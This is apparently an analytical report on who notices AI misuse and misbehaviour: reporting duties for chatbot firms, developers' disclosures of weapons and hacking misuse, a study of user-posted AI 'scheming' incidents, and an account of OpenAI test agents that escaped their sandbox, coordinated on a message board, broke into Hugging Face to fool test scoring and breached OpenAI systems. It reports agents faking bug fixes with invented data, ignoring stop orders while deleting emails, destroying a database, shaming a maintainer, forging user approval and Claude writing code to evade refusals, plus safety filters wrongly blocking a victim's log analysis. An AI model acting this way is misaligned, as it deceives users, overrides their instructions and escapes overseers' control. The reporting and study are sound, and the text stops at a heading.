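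The privacy argument is partly about surveillance. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the case raises the question of how to protect people from corporate as well as government surveillance while keeping the public safe. A duty to report implies that a company must monitor conversations, and it would have to read more private ones to show that it had complied.

The mental health argument is that some people will stop confiding. Someone with frightening thoughts that he has no wish to act on may tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor. If he expects the police to come, he may tell neither. A dangerous user may also keep quiet or move to a service that nobody monitors. Suppose a company refers 40 percent of its dangerous users, and a stricter policy would raise this to 60 percent of those who still reveal themselves. If the stricter policy leads a third of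 them to go silent, the company refers

0.60 × 2/3 = 40 percent

of the original group, so it has gained nothing. Meanwhile, many harmless people have lost somewhere to talk.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is. The only relevant observation in the court papers concerns Van Rootselaar herself. According to OpenAI, after a series of more cautious replies in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. She was reacting to the chatbot's answers, not to fear of the police, but her case suggests that a user can easily switch to another chatbot.

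Police visits can also go wrong. Officers may frighten or injure a person in a mental health crisis, or a teenager may end up with a police record because of a fictional story. These risks are a good reason to report fewer people to the police, but a weaker reason to tell nobody.

The threat of damages may already be changing OpenAI's behaviour. The victims of a missed attack can sue for large sums, while a person whom police question and release may never learn who reported him. A legal duty that punished only missed cases would widen this imbalance and encourage defensive reporting, as heavy fines can do at banks. A better duty would apply to explicit threats against identifiable people, protect companies that reasonably decided to report or not to report, and require them to publish what became of their referrals. It would still not cover some future killers, and the families in Tumbler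 Ridge could fairly object to that.

Companies can also warn someone other than the police. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it shuts the teenager's account over violence. A parent can judge far better than a reviewer whether a teenager is writing a horror story or planning an attack, and a wrong alert leads to an uncomfortable conversation at home rather than police detention. Corley noted that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, so such an alert might have reached her mother if the feature had existed and the two had linked their accounts. It would not have helped with the second account unless her mother had known about that one too.

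## Weapons and cyber misuse of AI: who is in a position to notice

A parent may recognise a teenager's horror story, but very few people could judge a request to tune a rocket's control software. Conversations about weapons work and hacking are technical and often dull, and the people doing this work usually hide its purpose. The AI developer may be the only outsider who sees these conversations before anyone gets hurt.

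### How developers found the cases they disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of misuse operations they have shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers 37 operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. (It also covers seven Chinese AI labs that copied the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models, which is a different problem and not counted here.) Four OpenAI publications from February to August 2026 describe another 11 operations. The table sorts all 48 by how the company first learned of them.

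| Company and area | Operations | Outside tip | Company's own work | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking | Russian espionage; ShinyHunters extortion; a Chinese group researching software flaws; a fake reseller of Claude; attacks on booking sites and AI firms; a French-speaking hacktivist | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons | Rockets in Yemen; a Chinese anti-torpedo system; a Russian drone swarm; Chinese air-defence targeting; Russian procurement; Chinese research on microwave weapons | 0 | 4 | 2 |
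| Anthropic, biology | Three virus projects and two on toxins or venoms | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic, influence | Nine propaganda or fake-news campaigns | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Anthropic, surveillance | Four Chinese operations, four Iranian, one Malian and one by a commercial vendor | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Anthropic, fraud | A network of fake dating apps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, all areas | Seven influence campaigns, three scam networks and one apparent attempt to recruit US officials | 2 | 1 | 8 |
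| Total | 48 | 4 | 13 | 31 |

The companies don't say where the first lead came from in 31 of the 48 operations (65 percent), so outsiders could have supplied it in anywhere from 8 to 73 percent of the 48. Neither company credits an outsider with finding any of the 17 hacking, weapons and biology operations, but they don't give a source for 12 of these, including all six hacking cases.

All four known tips concerned influence campaigns or scams. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that Meta gave OpenAI a lead on a Russian-linked writer of articles about Africa. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, supplied the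 lead for the case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). In another case, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI started from AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a wider Russian campaign. People outside the AI company can notice propaganda and scams because these have to reach the public to work, while rocket software does not.

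These shares cover only the cases the companies chose to publish. Anthropic says that it picked its most notable and novel cases, and neither company can list the operations it missed. The companies may have good reason not to say how they found a case, since describing exactly what triggered an investigation would help later offenders avoid detection. But they could label each case "classifier", "analyst", "partner company", "victim" or "press" without revealing much, and these labels would show whether outside reports help detect weapons and cyber misuse.

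### From first signal to ban

The ShinyHunters case is the best documented of the hacking operations with identifiable victims, although the record doesn't include its first signal. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude to search networks and extract data. In one break-in, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

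The thieves also stole their victims' keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacks appeared under a legitimate customer's name.

Anthropic detected and banned the accounts, added measures to catch the same people if they returned, and contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims to help repair the damage. It gives no dates for these steps, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic contacted any victim before the extortionists did. They also cannot tell whether anyone warned the software provider's 200 customers.

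When a theft takes three hours, a warning will usually come too late to help the first victim and can only protect the next one. The owner of the stolen key may be the most useful person to ask for a report. That customer doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, because a charge for work nobody in the firm ordered is good evidence that something is wrong.

One of the biology cases has a clearer beginning. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The matter could have ended there, since the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but staff investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute.

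Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. By the end of May, Anthropic had banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and other AI labs whose models were affected. The platform's operator was back within days and then changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

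Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Such research can also lead to vaccines, so a classifier alone cannot settle the case. Here the institute's name was more informative than the science, but a company can use that clue only if the user reveals it.

### What each observer can see

An AI developer sees plans that nobody else does, but it knows only what users type about events in the physical world. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and spread the work over many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The company learned of an apparently failed test launch because the engineers came back within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. Similarly, messages from scammers running a Cambodian romance scam suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars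 a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Suppliers may not see the intent behind an order. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to write to Chinese distributors about German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. The emails described the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation, and the manager claimed the instruments were for civilian biomedical work. A distributor reading such an email would have seen an ordinary request for a quote, apart from the Russian delivery address. Anthropic also saw the manager's briefings to the bureau's director, which openly described how to get round European trade controls.

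Anthropic says procurement is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane. The supplier's one advantage is that it can ask for proof of the end use and refuse to ship without it. The freight company that reported Khalid Aldawsari's phenol shipment did not need to know what he was planning.

Victims notice the damage at most. The Russian spies in Anthropic's case took over WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice someone else reading their messages, and an individual victim might never have found out. A security company that studies many victims can notice what they have in common, and Microsoft publicly described part of the same campaign in July 2026.

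Evidence from victims and developers is especially useful when combined. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with two hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. Someone had registered at least one of the accounts with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. OpenAI could learn little from the address until somebody connected it with the attacks.

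Associates are often good witnesses, but an organiser can deceive them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives used to spread propaganda in Latin America. It employed local researchers who, according to OpenAI, apparently did not know who they were working for. Anthropic makes the same point with the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

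### Reports from ordinary users

Chatbot users normally see nothing of one another's conversations, but people who are sent messages written by a chatbot do see some of its output. In April 2026 a Chinese company's dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Some of those people grew suspicious, and the company's software tracked which ones. But they had no way of knowing that Claude had written the messages, so they could hardly have complained to Anthropic.

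OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy last updated in May 2026, lists user reports, automated detection and human review as the three ways the company finds violations. OpenAI says it aims to review reports as quickly as possible and will tell people, "as appropriate", whether it acted on theirs. The policy does not give the number of reports or the share that led to action. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credits an ordinary user with finding any of the 48 operations, although a user could have found some of the 31 whose discovery the companies do not explain.

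People can also abuse a reporting channel to harm the person they report. One ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, described how operators provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators filed the complaints, but X had restricted his account. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who file unfounded reports. This might deter a prankster, but probably not a police unit with thousands of fake accounts.

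An AI developer can guard against false tips better than the police can, because it can read the accused user's conversations before acting. A vague tip about a stranger can take the police days to investigate and still turn up nothing. A developer may need only minutes to check the same tip if it names an account, and can drop it without anyone questioning the accused. So a developer can tolerate much lower precision than the police can, provided it checks each tip before passing anything on. But the person with the tip seldom knows which company or account to name.

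### What a DNA supplier can check

Someone who wants to build a virus may have to buy DNA, and the companies that make it to order have an unusually well-developed system for spotting dangerous customers. Many follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any close match. Staff also check who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether the order fits its work. If something looks wrong, they question the customer and can refuse the order. The US government advises companies to contact the FBI if they cannot resolve their concerns.

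Governments have mostly left these checks voluntary. The United States issued guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 White House framework limited federally funded researchers to buying from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider law on biotechnology.

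Screening can fail badly against a buyer who tries to evade it. When Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 companies supplied them. Evidence on false alarms is more limited, because no company or agency appears to regularly publish how many orders suppliers refuse or report. Most people who order pathogen DNA presumably have legitimate reasons, so requiring a report for every match would lead suppliers to report defensively, as banks do.

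The customer check is probably best at stopping an amateur with no laboratory. It would do much less about the working scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, some of whom had state support. A supplier would have seen a real institute ordering material that fitted its field. Anthropic's classifier has the same weakness. It mostly let the two toxin projects through because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons.

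### Models that run on the user's own machine

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run the model on their own computer. No company then sees the prompts, can ban the user, or keeps records that investigators could search after an attack.

In a rare case, OpenAI saw some of what happened after a refusal. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other documents from this user described teams running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen locally, though OpenAI could not confirm this or say which model, if any, had written the plan. OpenAI would not have learned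 that its refusal had failed to stop the campaign if the user had not come back for help with the wording.

A ban may achieve little once a system runs locally, as the Malian case shows. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant and stopped the design work, but says this did not affect the finished system.

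The remaining witnesses in such a case are employees of the phone companies, officials who use the system and the people it targets. None of them can usefully follow the standard advice to report suspicious activity to the authorities, because the state is the customer and is carrying out the activity itself. They would have to go to journalists, foreign governments or human rights groups.

Many people use monitored models when they could avoid them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns about American technology and trade policy that used ChatGPT, despite the official preference for local models described in the earlier documents. OpenAI said it could not tell why. The virologists' platform also went to great lengths to reach American models. But a developer can observe only the people who use its monitored models,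 so it cannot estimate how many others work offline.

A provider can also miss what happens on its own servers. The virologists' platform sent its traffic through a service that stored no conversations, and the French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign.

### Does central monitoring make other reports unnecessary?

There is a serious argument that AI developers are better placed than the public to notice weapons and cyber misuse. A developer can search every conversation and may find a project while it is still a plan. No neighbour or shopkeeper is known to have reported the rocket engineers in Yemen, and probably none could have understood their code. Where the companies state how a case began, 13 began with their own work and only four with outside tips. Appeals to the public would also bring in many reports about harmless chemists and security researchers.

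However, these figures cover only people who used a monitored model and got caught. Whether other observers are redundant depends on how many dangerous groups the developer cannot see. In a hypothetical example, 100 groups are working on a weapon, and suppliers notice and report 20 percent of them, regardless of which model the groups use.

| | Found by developers | Added by suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
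| 60 groups use monitored models, and developers find 80% of those | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| 60 groups use monitored models, and developers find 95% of those | 57 | 9 | 66 |
| 20 groups use monitored models, and developers find 80% of those | 16 | 17 | 33 |

In the first row, fairly inattentive suppliers detect about as many additional groups as developers would by raising their own detection rate from 80 to 95 percent. In the last row, where most groups have moved to open-weight models, suppliers detect slightly more groups than developers do, even though the suppliers are no more alert than before.

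Suppliers would add less to detection if they overlooked the same groups that developers do, as DNA companies might with state laboratories. A hacker may also need no unusual supplies, since stolen passwords and someone else's computing account can be enough. If the hacker also runs an open-weight model, the first report will usually have to come from a victim or a security company, after at least one break-in.

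## Finding AI misbehaviour in users' public posts

Users seldom see other people's misuse of AI, but they are well placed to notice when an AI system disobeys them. Someone whose coding assistant has deleted a database probably knows before the assistant's developer does, and may post a screenshot on X.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, has tried to build a warning system from users' public posts about AI misbehaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched five months of these posts for *Scheming in the wild*, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether users' reports can reveal the early stages of loss of control over AI.

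The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system acts covertly if it conceals its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. Its goals are misaligned if they differ from what its developer or user intended. The paper also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be covert or misaligned without being both, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop would qualify.

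CLTR now continues the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which, according to Eastern Eye, calls every such case a loss-of-control incident. A stricter definition also requires that the operators fail to notice or stop the system promptly. In all of these cases, someone noticed the behaviour and posted about it, though often they noticed only after the damage was done.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

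The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post qualified if it mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search words ranged from "goal misgeneralization" to "wtf", so most of the results were irrelevant.

The researchers first screened these posts with a cheap, fast language model instructed to keep borderline cases. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure, and kept posts that scored at least 5.

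Many of those posts described the same events. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days of each other. A final check of the larger groups corrected some of these merges. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's email, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

| Stage | What remained | Number | Share of previous stage |
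|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts with an image or chat link | 3,391,950 | – |
| Screening | Possible reports | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scoring | Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Removing duplicates | Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The "manual review" involved less human work than the phrase suggests. The researchers concentrated on the highest-scoring incidents and those that illustrated particular behaviours, and sometimes looked into the background, so most of the 698 incidents depend on the model's judgement. The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for manual review in the final check for duplicates.

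The appendix also shows how hard it is to count separate events. The software had merged five posts about Replit, a coding service, and the final check split them into five incidents. But according to the appendix's own descriptions, one post was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents, and two were later reports of events already on the list. The earliest of the five, about a deleted database of more than 1,200 executives' records, seems to describe an event from July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that a post can appear months after the incident it describes.

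### What the yield measures

The study found

698 / 183,420 ≈ 0.38 percent,

or one incident for every 263 posts that passed the first screen. The authors call these posts transcripts, although some probably contained no conversation, since any image was enough to qualify.

This yield does not measure how often AI systems scheme, because its denominator is the set of posts that a model flagged as possibly relevant, which excludes the vast number of uneventful conversations that nobody posted. If the first model had used a looser standard and let through twice as many posts without finding any more incidents, the yield would have fallen to 0.19 percent with no change in how any AI system behaved. The numerator also excludes incidents that people did not notice or did not post about.

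The yield is about a twelfth of that for vetted SARs, 4.6 percent of which led to an FBI investigation, but a false alarm does far less harm here. An irrelevant post takes a model a few seconds to process, and no agent questions anyone's neighbours. The search is for misbehaviour by software rather than by people, and the researchers removed usernames before they read the posts. A system like this can tolerate very low precision if the later stages work well.

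Recall is harder to judge because the paper does not report how many real incidents were among the roughly 3.2 million posts the first model rejected. If one in 10,000 of those posts described a real incident, the screen lost about 320, more than a third of the number that eventually scored 5 or more. A stronger model could rescore a random sample of 100,000 rejected posts, which would turn up about ten incidents at that rate.

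### How reliable the scores are

A score reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the behaviour.

| Score | Roughly what it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of uncertain credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
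| 8 | As above, but more severe or strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of a serious case | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents barely qualified. Only 30 scored 7 or more, or about one for every 6,100 screened posts.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The authors measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

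The agreement measure weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77.

The authors wrote that the model exceeded human agreement, but this comparison flatters it. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less noisy than either expert's score alone. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert as good as the first two would agree with their average at about

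0.70 / √((1 + 0.70) / 2) ≈ 0.76.

The model did about as well as another expert would have, which is a good result. But it was selected as the best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

The bigger problem is that real incidents were rare among the 183,420 posts, while the 52 test posts were chosen to include examples of each behaviour. If the model wrongly scored one irrelevant post in 400 as a 5, it would produce about 450 false reports, or half of the 895. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error that rare. Experts could instead read a random 100 of the 895 posts without seeing the model's scores. If they agreed with the model on 60, the list's precision would be around 60 percent.

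### Four incidents of different severity

CofounderGPT, a coding agent, repeatedly told its user it had fixed a dashboard bug, then invented data that made the fix appear to work. The user lost some time and trust. Common Dreams quotes the agent's explanation that it was rushing "so you'd stop being angry".

In the most widely shared case, an AI agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly ordered it to stop. In another case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ran a command that destroyed a live service, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions.

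The only incident to score 8 began when an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that shamed him by name and accused him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

Destroying the database did more damage than publishing the blog post, but it is weaker evidence of scheming, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions could have run the same command. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their more severe cases are generally weaker evidence of scheming. Even the matplotlib agent was not very covert, since it attacked Shambaugh in public, although some posts said it also resubmitted its code under another name.

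Many of the reports also include a confession that the AI system produced when its user confronted it. Such confessions are weak evidence of motive, because a chatbot accused of lying may agree even if the accusation is wrong. The paper similarly warns that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

In *Research finds AI 'scheming' is increasing*, the columnist Bordoloi (2026) objects that the study relies on language rather than data to make its case, and that the word "scheming" implies human intent. He is right about the label, since "misbehaviour" would describe most of the 698 events better. But the label doesn't affect whether they happened, and a company that has lost its database needs to know what its agent did, whatever the reason. The distinction between misunderstanding and deliberate concealment matters more for prediction, because misunderstandings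 should become rarer as models improve, while concealment might not.

### The fivefold rise

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,200 to 53,400. Dividing one by the other,

4.9 / 1.7 ≈ 2.9,

so the share of these posts that led to a counted incident nearly tripled. General growth in online discussion of AI misbehaviour cannot explain that part of the rise.

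Chance cannot explain the rise either. In the paper's statistical model, daily incidents grew by about 47 percent a month. Adjusting for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI reduced the trend to 0.008 a day on a logarithmic scale, or about 27 percent a month. But these tests only show that the number of documented incidents rose. At least three changes could have caused that, as these invented figures illustrate.

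| | Tasks given to AI agents | Incidents per million tasks | Share posted with good evidence | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 million | 13 | 5% | 65 |
| Last month, if only use grew | 490 million | 13 | 5% | about 320 |
| Last month, if only behaviour worsened | 100 million | 64 | 5% | about 320 |
| Last month, if only posting grew | 100 million | 13 | 24.5% | about 320 |

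Greater use probably explains much of the increase. Developers released at least nine new models and agent frameworks during the study, including OpenClaw, which came out in November 2025, so it can hardly have contributed to the first month's incidents. People were also giving AI systems different work. An agent with access to someone's files can delete them, and its user is much more likely to post about that than about a chatbot misunderstanding a question. Comparing incidents with the number of posts doesn't correct for these changes, because the number of posts measures how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it.

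Attention may also have contributed. The matplotlib story spread in February, within the last month of the study, and could have prompted other users to post their own screenshots. Removing duplicates eliminates repeated accounts of one event, but not accounts of separate events that people would otherwise not have posted about. A change in who was posting could also have raised the share of posts that scored 5 or more. A programmer who shares a full log supplies better evidence than someone who complains about a chatbot's tone, so an influx of programmers would increase that share.

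Invented screenshots could explain the rise only if they became more common among the posts that scored well. That is possible, since a dramatic screenshot can attract a large audience. The scoring prompt excluded jokes and promotions, but a careful fake would look like a real case. According to the paper, users cannot doctor the chats behind shared links, so the researchers could repeat the calculation using only links to see whether the rise remains. This would exclude many cases involving agents, which mostly appear as screenshots.

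Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could reflect more use, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave, and that finding the main causes will take further work. Common Dreams nevertheless told readers that AI models were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October, a claim that would require knowing how often people used the models.

### The counts since March

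In August the observatory announced that incidents had almost doubled in a month, from 158 in June to 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). After a low point in June, incidents mostly returned to the level of early spring. They averaged 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July.

The announcement also mentioned a record, which DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news brief, puts at 11.3 incidents a day over the 30 days to 7 August, about 13 percent above the spring figure. The brief gives a running total of 1,664 incidents by 9 August.

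The fall to June more likely reflects fewer people posting, perhaps because deleted inboxes had stopped being news, than a change in the AI agents themselves. Use of agents is unlikely to have halved between March and June, and their behaviour probably did not improve that much either. Agents were in the news again by July, since several cases of them breaking out of laboratory tests became public that summer. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its counts depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post about problems. It also reports that the share of more serious cases had grown, which is harder to explain by a change in attention, though serious cases are also the ones people most want to share.

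In some newer cases, agents forged a user's approval or imitated his writing style to authorise their own actions. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If they also published the number of tasks their agents performed, outsiders could calculate the rate of serious incidents per task.

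Other projects have taken different approaches. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test that compared how eight language models and two expert reviewers classified incidents. The tracker starts from the AI Incident Database, which added 148 entries from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), fewer than half as many as the observatory counted in July alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for early signs of a threat. Verma (2026), writing for the same institute in December, argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection had still not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

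### Reading posts compared with running a hotline

To use a hotline, someone must decide that an event is serious enough to report, find the right number and accept the consequences. Many friends and relatives of violent attackers never made a report. CLTR's method doesn't depend on people making reports, because it uses what they already post to complain, to warn others or to ask whether others have had the same experience. These people also have no legal duty to report, so they have no reason to do so just to protect themselves from penalties.

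However, the observatory can't ask questions as a hotline could, and the details often matter. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user into a class, "without any request". In Holistic AI's (2026) version, the user had asked whether the agent could move him up the list but had not told it to remove anyone. Asking him could have settled which version was right. The observatory's authors suggest contacting the people who post, which would make it more like a hotline.

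The method can also be slow. Software can find a post within minutes, as the paper points out, but only after someone has noticed the problem and written about it. One user spent months submitting edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, while the chatbot Grok invented ticket numbers and review queues for the edits. The user posted about it only after Grok said that the tickets and queues did not exist.

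Many incidents never reach X. Employees often cannot share what happened on a company's systems, and X's users are disproportionately programmers and AI enthusiasts, so failures in a hospital or a school are less likely to appear. AI developers see far more incidents than appear on X. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

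The most worrying omission is successful concealment, because users can only post about deception they have discovered. The 698 incidents therefore come from AI systems that hid their actions badly or not at all. If later systems hide their actions better, the count could fall while the danger grows. Other people affected may not realise that an AI system was involved either. For example, the gym member who lost a place to the OpenClaw agent would have seen only a cancelled booking.

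## Two AI incidents of July 2026 and who noticed them

In July 2026 two organisations were in a similar position to that gym member. Agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Both developers had records of what their systems did, but neither realised at the time that anything had gone wrong outside the company.

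### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and it ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began getting out on 8 July. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and broke into some of the company's live systems between 11 and 13 July.

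OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

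Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, states that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so detection took five days at most. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An early warning during the weekend may have waited until Monday, although the company does not say so.

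Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions, so it could tell that the intruder was a swarm of AI agents. It did not know who was running them or which model they used. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and published what it knew.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company, where test agents had broken into its infrastructure. Staff investigating the alert on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its breach, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

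### The alerts OpenAI saw

OpenAI had received several warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

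The same server crashed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

The hindsight defence is fairly convincing for the June alert, because a hacking test constantly produces suspicious traffic. It is much weaker for 5 July, when staff knew that something had taken administrator control of a server that the tests relied on. They treated it as a software flaw, which it was, but the agents had also shown that they would look for such flaws and share them. The incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the June responders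 had already found one such board.

This account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and its remit did not include OpenAI's investigation of the incident. The account is unflattering enough to be broadly credible, but nobody outside the company has checked why staff made these decisions.

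Better monitoring might have prevented the incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI says the guardrails already in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had a reason to remove safeguards that block hacking, since they would have prevented the test from measuring what the models could do. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not have interfered with that measurement.

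A fuller conversation on 17 July could also have helped. OpenAI had known for nearly two weeks that something had taken over one of its servers, and Hugging Face may already have had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If the two companies had shared this information, they might have made the connection three days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped the tests before agents broke into its own infrastructure on 19 July.

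When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it first sent its logs to commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. A small organisation might not have had that option. The refusals were false positives that affected the people best placed to report the attack. Hugging Face sent feedback to the model providers, who could also offer verified security teams a way past the filters.

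### The false tip in Philadelphia

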